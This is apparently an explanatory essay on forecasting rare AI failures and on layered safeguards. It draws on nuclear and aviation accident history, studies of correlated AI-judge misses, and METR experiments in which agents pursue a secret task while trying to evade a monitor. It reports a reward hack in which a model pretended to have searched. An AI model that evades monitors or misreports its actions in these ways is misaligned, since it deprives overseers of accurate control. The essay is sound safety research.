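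For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.67 at one prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 at one in 100,000. The developer should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although the test may never have produced one.

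In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That margin is wide, since any true value from 0.1% to 10% would be within a factor of ten of a 1% forecast. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and did not examine changes in the kind of prompts people send.

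The forecast depends on the line continuing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be badly wrong if the line bends, or if the test lacks a rare and especially dangerous kind of prompt. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the line described only the milder prompts.

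The problem also appeared with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

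Their remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest scores follow a line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst risks. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also caution that a model may learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer.

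Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for the increase. If an altered model produces a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, the evaluator counts each occurrence as a thousandth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies this method to the possible continuations of a single prompt. The method does not require a straight-line relationship, but the evaluator has to specify the failure in advance. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures can itself be dangerous.

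*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines both ideas, estimating the risk of each prompt efficiently and then extrapolating to unseen ones. Its test used 309 requests with 25 rewordings of each, split at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The evaluation set therefore probably included a rewording of almost every deployment prompt, which makes this a weak test of how well the forecast works for unfamiliar requests.

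OpenAI's method relies less on naming failures beforehand. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply and have the new model write one instead. They measure known kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and search for unknown ones. OpenAI said in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had begun using this method in its pre-release safety reviews.

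When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts across 20 categories were no better overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model. The largest error was for a form of reward hacking in which the model used its browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce.

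Better engineering would not remove the limit on sample size. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Importance sampling might help find it, but Williams and colleagues note that this would not be enough if the failure depends on a new tool that the model has too little occasion to use in the old conversations.

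## What nuclear power, aviation and accident research found

Nuclear power and aviation could not achieve very low failure rates through testing either. Both came to rely on layers of safeguards and lessons from operation, and decades of accidents and near misses show how well this combination worked. Researchers who have studied those events disagree about whether good organisation can prevent the worst accidents or only postpone them.

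### When a safety device causes the accident

The pessimistic view comes from Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He thought systems are prone to accidents when they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes interactive complexity as the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the rest, leaving little time to work out what is going wrong.

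A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, unlike a dam, which is tightly coupled but fairly simple, or a university, which is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow therefore expected a nuclear plant to have an accident sooner or later that nobody had foreseen, however well its managers ran it. He called such accidents "normal". He thought adding safeguards would not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the others.

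In 1966, part of a safety feature came loose and caused a partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. The reactor's designers had worried that molten fuel from a damaged core might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. According to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, they added cone-shaped guides late in the design to spread the fuel out, and covered the guides with thin sheets of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point. Some of the zirconium came loose, and the liquid sodium coolant carried it up against the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports that it blocked about 97% of the flow to two fuel assemblies. Nearly 40% of one assembly melted, and about 25% of the other. Engineers later decided that the type of accident the zirconium was meant to protect against could not occur, and they restarted the reactor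 without it.

Fermi is good evidence that a safeguard can cause an accident, but weaker evidence that such accidents are unforeseeable. Lochbaum points out that design reviewers could have asked what would happen if the lining broke loose. The operators also had months of warning. In June 1966, the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20–25% hotter than that leaving others, and in August the difference reached 40–47%. The operators suspected faulty sensors, moved four fuel elements to check, and carried on in October although the readings were still high. Seven years earlier, the operators of another sodium-cooled reactor, in California, had dismissed the same signs while fuel was melting.

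### Organisations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, a nuclear plant and other organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features these researchers thought such organisations shared. Leaders put safety first, staff train constantly, and people close to a danger have authority to respond. The organisation studies its near misses and has backups for equipment and people. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches the aircraft.

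Dulac and colleagues doubt that these examples refute Perrow. Roberts had proposed counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. They object that almost any organisation still in business would pass this test, because one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. An accident rate would be a better measure, and by that standard landing on an aircraft carrier is fairly dangerous.

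They also argue that the organisations in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings in bad weather. These organisations also used technology that changed slowly, and the Berkeley researchers themselves described staff who knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing".

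Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems and had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or would leave it dependent on a backup. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank during launch for two decades, and engineers still did not fully understand why. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, senior managers dismissed a foam strike because many earlier ones had done no serious harm. After many survivable failures, people can come to believe a fault is harmless when they have only been lucky.

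### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The organisation in charge of these weapons was as likely as any to have the money, discipline and motive to avoid accidents. Sagan found a long series of near misses, several of which involved the safeguards themselves. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, but the near misses made this weaker evidence for the optimists than it seemed.

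In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from Thule Air Base in Greenland. Part of its job was to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, they could tell whether the cause was an attack or a broken communications link. If the bomber had hit the base, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the crew at once, and might have concluded that an attack had begun.

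Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained these events better. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the military had "less success than we knew" but more than anyone could reasonably have expected. He attributes the problems to inherent limits on organisational safety, not to incompetence. A few decades without a detonation are compatible with either theory. The near misses are better evidence, although Sagan had to judge how close each one came to disaster.

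Sagan later examined redundancy more closely in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which asks whether extra guards make nuclear sites more secure. He identified three ways in which they might not:

- An added safeguard can bring a common-cause failure with it. An extra guard, for instance, might be the insider who helps thieves past all the others.
- People may check less carefully because they expect somebody else to check.
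- Managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

In August 2007, as Sagan recounts in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its pilots believed were conventional. Nobody had double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The aircraft spent more than 24 hours on runways without the armed guards that nuclear weapons normally require.

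In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system on a computer and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses as the number of guards rose. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often its harm outweighs the benefit of another guard. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies that Sagan's arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and notes that Sagan acknowledges this. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

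### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks Perrow and the Berkeley group, like most safety engineers, were wrong to treat an accident as a chain of failures. That view suggests making each part more reliable or adding barriers between parts. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), she instead treats safety as a control problem, where the aim is to keep the whole system, including its managers and maintenance crews, within limits that prevent harm.

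In this model, a controller is a person or program that acts on a picture of the system's current state and updates that picture from feedback. An accident can occur when the picture is wrong, even if every part works. According to Dulac and colleagues, this is probably how the Mars Polar Lander crashed. Its legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded during descent. The software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as designed. A backup computer running the same program would also have shut down the engines.

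Leveson also looks for causes long before the accident. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes how cost-cutting gradually weakened the many layers of protection at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. Managers turned off refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced staff. No single decision made the plant lethal, but together they meant that almost any slip could cause disaster. A similar leak the year before was a precursor that did much less harm. Calculations of joint miss rates therefore need to account for tight budgets, which can weaken several safeguards at once even when their equipment has nothing in common.

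The record of modern airliners supports part of Leveson's argument. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern airliner accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its specification and safety requirements. The mistakes occurred earlier, when engineers failed to identify a hazard or set requirements that did not cover it. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, the design had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

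Leveson considers Perrow too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he examined. Designers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify a system or loosen the coupling between its parts. They can add protections that work without predicting the cause of an accident, such as lifeboats on a ship. Engineers in many industries now use methods based on Leveson's model. Her work shows what older methods overlook more clearly than it shows how many accidents the new ones prevent, and she says scientific comparisons between them are only beginning.

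### Five levels of defence and one flood

The nuclear industry has the most developed version of defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels, each taking over if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
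| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Limit the course and effects of severe accidents | Extra equipment and measures, accident management |
| 5 | Reduce harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

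The advisers prioritized prevention because a plant generally becomes less predictable once it leaves normal conditions. They also said that having several safeguards does not justify running a plant while one is missing. An AI developer that followed this rule would stop its agents whenever their monitor was down, even if the sandbox still worked.

Independence between levels is a key element of the doctrine, and the IAEA advisers warned in 1996 that fire, flooding or an earthquake could impair several levels at once. This happened at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid. The running reactors shut down automatically and diesel generators started up to power the cooling, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators. The IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* notes that the backup batteries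 could supply power for only a limited time and that the water had reached some of them too.

The flood disabled many of the safety systems at level 3, and three reactor cores melted. It also weakened level 4, because operators trying to manage a severe accident had lost many of their instruments and were working in the dark amid debris. The earthquake and tsunami had also damaged roads and communications across the region, which hampered the emergency response outside the plant.

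An IAEA mission concluded that the plant's defence in depth against tsunamis had been insufficient. In 2008, the plant owner's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could rise more than 15 metres above sea level, far higher than the plant's defences allowed for, but managers asked for further study instead of strengthening the defences.

The one generator that survived was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. It supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6, which were already shut down for maintenance. Its differences from the other generators mattered more than the number of generators. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary of the agency's findings, likewise says that defence in depth remains valid but its layers need more independence and diversity.

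### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

Fukushima's owner failed to act on a calculation, but before Three Mile Island the industry had a warning from an actual event. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators turned off the emergency cooling because an instrument wrongly indicated that the system was full. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014), written by the shift supervisor that day, describes an event that began almost exactly like the later accident.

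An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident under other conditions. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An engineer at another utility raised a similar concern in 1978, and the company took nine months to reply. The company also did not tell its customers that the valves had stuck open nine times at its plants.

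On 28 March 1979, thirteen months after the engineer's warning, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed. Technicians had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. In Leveson's terms, wrong feedback gave the operators a wrong picture of the reactor. More than 100 alarms also went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

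The accident might have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The containment building, the plant's last physical barrier, still held most of the radioactive material, and investigators estimated that the release would cause fewer than one additional cancer death among the two million people living nearby. Containment made it possible to learn from a meltdown without a public catastrophe.

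Individual engineers had noticed mild failures, but no one in the industry was responsible for getting the lesson to every control room. At Three Mile Island, staff without nuclear training screened the reports from other plants, and the training department gave one two-hour class a year on those reports.

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It collects reports of events, tells other plants what to change and sends experienced staff to inspect each plant. It can also put pressure on a poor performer, because the heads of the other companies see its ratings and insurers take them into account. These companies have reason to care because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

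James Ellis, then the institute's head, told a presidential commission in 2010 that a typical nuclear plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. He said plants' electricity output had risen from about 63% to about 91% of what they could produce at full power.

These figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from sharing lessons, because regulators also tightened their rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and owners had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Emergency shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of meltdown risk. American power reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, but by the rule of three, that only excludes rates above about one in 1,500 reactor-years. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose earlier warning had done much to explain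 Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid. Only a metal lining about a centimetre thick was left to hold back the pressure. People at the plant had ignored signs of corrosion for years.

### Reporting and investigation in aviation

Aviation had a similar failure to share a warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

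The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, responded by setting up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, many about mistakes that left no damage for an investigator to find.

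Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) responsible for determining the cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States. The board is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator's decisions. But it can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to make them.

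Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that air passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 39-fold improvement. Reporting and investigation explain some of this improvement, because they showed engineers and trainers which problems to fix. But accident rates had already fallen steeply in the 1960s, before confidential reporting existed, and later improvements also came from better engines, flight simulators and devices that warn pilots of nearby ground or aircraft. Nobody has an otherwise identical industry without reporting to compare with aviation, so the effect of reporting is hard to isolate. The reports also can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because they are voluntary and an increase may mean more danger or more willingness to report.

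A recent accident shows what happens when nobody acts on the information. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that aircraft and helicopters had already come unsafely close near the airport thousands of times, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). After a near miss at the same location in 2013, a working group had advised the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route. The FAA left it in place and closed the relevant section only after the crash, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

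The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says the Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports and took only a limited part in safety reporting. The Army was therefore poorly placed to notice that its crews routinely flew above the permitted height.

### The conditions for learning, and which of them AI has

Learning worked best in these industries when a lesson from one unit applied to many others. Airlines fly thousands of aircraft of the same type, and Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had reactors from the same supplier. This advantage is much greater in AI, because a developer may run millions of identical copies of a model and can correct them all with one update. But the copies also share their faults, and they do very different work, so a repair that suits an agent writing software may be irrelevant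 to one handling payments.

The failures also had to be survivable. Most AI failures so far have been survivable, partly because the systems had limited abilities and access. The accident at Three Mile Island was survivable because engineers had built a containment strong enough to hold after the systems inside it failed. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a sandbox, which offers little protection once the agent has legitimate access to a company's live systems.

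Nuclear and aviation regulators can keep an unsafe plant or aircraft out of service, and aviation also has independent investigators. In AI, some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, and some authorities can restrict a model, but there is no close counterpart to the NTSB, which has a standing duty to investigate and publish its findings. Developers still do much of the investigating themselves. The Washington collision suggests that an AI investigator would also need a regulator willing to act on its advice.

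AI differs most from these industries in how quickly it changes. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so pilots and engineers have years to apply what they learn about it. AI developers often replace a model within months. Bloomfield and Rushby add that aviation authorities certify software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the settings in which people will use it. That makes it hard even to list the hazards.

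Leveson compares technology that advances faster than engineers' understanding of it to the high-pressure steam engines of the early nineteenth century, whose boilers exploded frequently. Engineers added safety devices, but these did not solve the problem because nobody properly understood how pressure built up or how corrosion weakened the metal. Accident rates fell rapidly once engineers understood these processes, well after the middle of the century.

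## Experiments on stacked safeguards and automated monitors

The history of nuclear power and aviation rarely shows how much a single safeguard contributed, because nobody can rerun an accident with that safeguard removed. With software, researchers can give the same cases to several safeguards and count how often all of them fail, but somebody has to invent the cases.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

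In the early 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them together, and taking the majority output. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs in its wing-flap controls, and the system disconnected if their outputs disagreed. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than usual because the majority vote would compensate. The approach works only if different teams make different mistakes.

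Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

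Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently (the reported test statistic implies a prediction of about 126). Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, two programmers checking whether three points lie on a straight line both handled only one of the two possible arrangements. As a result, one program failed 231 times and the other failed in 37 of those same cases. Students from both universities shared faults like this, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several that other programs also had. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern when some inputs are hard for everyone.

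Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. One very unreliable program inflates the expected number, because its failures often coincide with others by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs, two or more failed together on 419 cases, compared with about 5 expected.

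Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether a circle of a given size can cover three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, thin triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that covers them, so the programs reported that the points did not fit when they did. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages. The programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests had no failures, so using only Codex would have helped more than mixing suppliers. But nobody could have known to choose Codex before running the tests.

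Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But the worst program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. A vote therefore protects well against one bad program, but not when two of the three share a mistake. The experiment used only one specification, which has been public for decades, and Ron and colleagues point out that the models share training data. Ghanem cites a second repetition with coding agents in 2026 that also found many shared failures.

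### More capable models make more similar mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 130 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that the mistakes overlapped more as the models improved.

Simple agreement is a misleading measure because accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. The usual correction is

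similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

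Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this, and the researchers do not know the full cause.

They also asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. The larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba judged 71% of the smaller one's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. In weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one, the stronger model gained more when its mistakes differed from its supervisor's.

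Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure how much an AI reviewer overlooks the flaws of a similar model. The ratio is the reviewer's miss rate on that model's flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If the reviewer misses 30% of that model's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, whereas independence would give a ratio of 1.

Goel and colleagues tested models that are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from recognising a dangerous action. Their results are a reason to expect monitors to share blind spots, but they do not show how often two monitors would miss the same dangerous action.

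### Rules and AI judges facing the same dangerous actions

Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire measured this directly in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026). The study used 1,119 test cases, each an action that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database. According to the test labels, a safeguard should block 560 of these actions, allow 379 and warn about 180.

Yang tested five layers. One was a set of 174 fixed rules, each searching an action's text for a particular pattern. The other four were AI judges, meaning chat models that read the action and give a verdict. They were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every layer could allow an action, warn, block it or refer it to a human reviewer. The table shows how two of the pairs performed on the 560 dangerous actions, with referrals counted as catches.

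| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first layer | 75 (13.4%) | 59 (10.5%) |
| Missed by the second layer | 59 (10.5%) | 59 (10.5%) |
| Missed by both, if independent | 8 (1.4%) | 6 (1.1%) |
| Missed by both, observed | 7 (1.3%) | 29 (5.2%) |

Opus missed 10.5% of all dangerous actions and 9% of those that got past the rules (7 of 75), so it did about as well on the rules' failures as on dangerous actions overall. But as a second judge after Haiku, it missed 29 of the 59 dangerous actions that Haiku had missed (49%), even though the two models were equally accurate.

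Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all equally good, that would let through the same share of dangerous actions. If P is the share that both layers miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, then

n = ln P / ln g

For the rules and Opus, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and P = 7/560 = 0.0125, so n = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06. For the two judges, g = 0.105 and P = 29/560 = 0.052, so n = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32. The rules and one judge were equivalent to two full layers, while two judges were equivalent to about one and a third.

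These estimates come from small numbers of joint misses. The 95% interval is 1.72 to 2.48 for the rules and Opus and 1.16 to 1.49 for the two judges, so the pairs clearly differ, but the exact values are uncertain. The lowest possible n is 1 only when both layers have the same miss rate. When one layer is much better than the other, g is higher than the better layer's miss rate, and n exceeds 1 even if the worse layer misses every action that the better one misses. Yang therefore reports the minimum n for each pair. The minimum is 1.06 for the rules and Opus and 1.00 for the two judges, so unequal miss rates make little difference here.

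The other combinations followed the same pattern. With referrals counted as misses, any two of the four judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the rules combined with any one judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65. Yang also tried a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as theirs did with one another. A second judge from a different supplier is therefore unlikely to add much protection.

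Yang's study detected no link between the rules' misses and the judges' misses. Yang does not claim that the two are independent, because a statistical test with limits set in advance could not establish that. It is also unclear why the judges fail together. The difficulty of the cases accounts for between 32% and 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on the method of calculation. Disguised commands do not seem to explain the rest, since judges missed these together less often than other dangerous actions.

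### Why the more accurate layer added less

The three Claude judges together let 32 of the 560 dangerous actions through, with referrals counted as misses. Adding the rules as another layer would have caught 28 of those 32, while adding GPT-5.5 would have caught only 13, even though GPT-5.5 missed fewer dangerous actions when tested alone (9.8%, compared with 13.9% for the rules).

GPT-5.5 missed 59% of the actions that got past all three other judges, six times its overall miss rate, because actions that get past three chat models tend to get past a fourth. The rules match patterns in the text and don't depend on understanding what an action would do, so what made an action hard for the judges to catch mostly didn't make it hard for the rules to catch.

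Improving one layer may also add nothing to the whole set. An extra package of cloud computing rules lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it stopped no further actions when combined with any three judges, because the judges already stopped everything the new rules caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own but still caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

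A layer's measured accuracy can also depend on what happens after its verdict. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest of the four judges, if somebody reads those referrals and stops every action, but 9.8% if nobody reads them and the actions go ahead. Counting referrals as catches rather than misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favor. The study included no human reviewers, so it cannot show which miss rate is closer to what a company would experience.

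### How far the result carries

Yang's project produced both the rules and the test cases, which matters most for the rules' miss rate. The project tuned the rules on one collection of cases, and when cases in a second collection exposed a missing rule, it added that rule. On these two collections, the rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions. On a third, which mainly covered cloud systems that the rules did not target, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. A layer that misses half of all dangerous actions lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two are independent.

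The rules' independence is also less certain on unfamiliar material. The third collection had only 87 dangerous actions, too few to confirm by itself that rules and judges overlap less than two judges do. Yang also tested the layers on a collection of risky code from another research team. The rules missed 77% of the 558 cases that all three Claude judges completed, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On this code, the rule-judge pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

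The study also did not test the safeguards against an opponent that adapted to them. Adaptive attackers do better against layered defences than a fixed set of test cases suggests.

Yang requested one version of Opus as a judge, but a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases, and in 36 of those only a log of the model behind each call revealed the change. Versions can differ greatly. A newer version of Sonnet missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 harmless ones out of 379, while an older version missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. The difference between pairs of judges and pairs that included the rules held despite these version changes, which makes it more credible than any single miss rate in the study. Unless developers record which model produced each verdict, a monitor's miss rate could quadruple without anyone knowing why.

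### Agents with a hidden second task

Each verdict in Yang's study concerned a single proposed action, but a monitor usually has to read a whole trajectory, in which a few harmful steps may be scattered among hundreds of useful ones. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes an experiment on this harder problem. METR gave each agent an ordinary task and a secret second one, and told it to complete both without alerting a monitor. The six ordinary tasks ranged from looking up a fact to completing a machine-learning exercise, and the nine secret ones from counting the odd numbers in a list to installing software with a known security flaw.

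The monitor received the ordinary task and the agent's trajectory, and estimated the probability that the agent was also doing something else. METR set the threshold for each agent-monitor pair so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. Fixing the false alarm rate makes the miss rates easier to compare.

More capable monitors caught more of the secret tasks, but agents also completed more of them undetected as their own capability increased. METR measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. When monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent succeeded undetected. A developer that upgrades its agents but keeps the old monitor should therefore expect the miss rate to rise, even if nothing has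 gone wrong with the monitor.

This matters for cost, since a monitor as capable as the agent is expensive to run on everything the agent does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents such experiments as a way to find out which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply developers can provide them. Specialized training matters as well as general capability. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* describes a fairly small model trained specifically to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that it hides from its developers. It did better than several monitors without that training, including Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

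Some of the monitors in METR's experiment detected the suspicious behaviour but classified it as acceptable. One identified that an agent had run a program that looks for security weaknesses, but concluded that this could be part of the ordinary task. Other monitors could not process the longest trajectories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest monitor, failed in this way in 23% of runs, and METR counted those runs as unflagged. In real use, a developer could prevent these misses by splitting long trajectories into parts, but only if the monitor reported that it had not processed the whole trajectory.

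The detection rates would probably be lower for an agent practiced at concealment. METR did not train its agents to hide what they were doing, and most of them behaved conspicuously. A few hidden tasks biased the rates downward, because the agent could do nearly all the work in its reasoning and leave almost no visible trace. The percentages are also rough, because there were few tasks and each threshold depended on only about six innocent runs.

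### What the chain of thought adds

When METR's monitors had access only to GPT-5's actions, they caught an average of 52% of the runs in which it completed a secret task. When they also had access to its chain of thought, they caught 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 72% to 78%. METR originally reported a much larger gain for GPT-5 and corrected these figures in July 2026.

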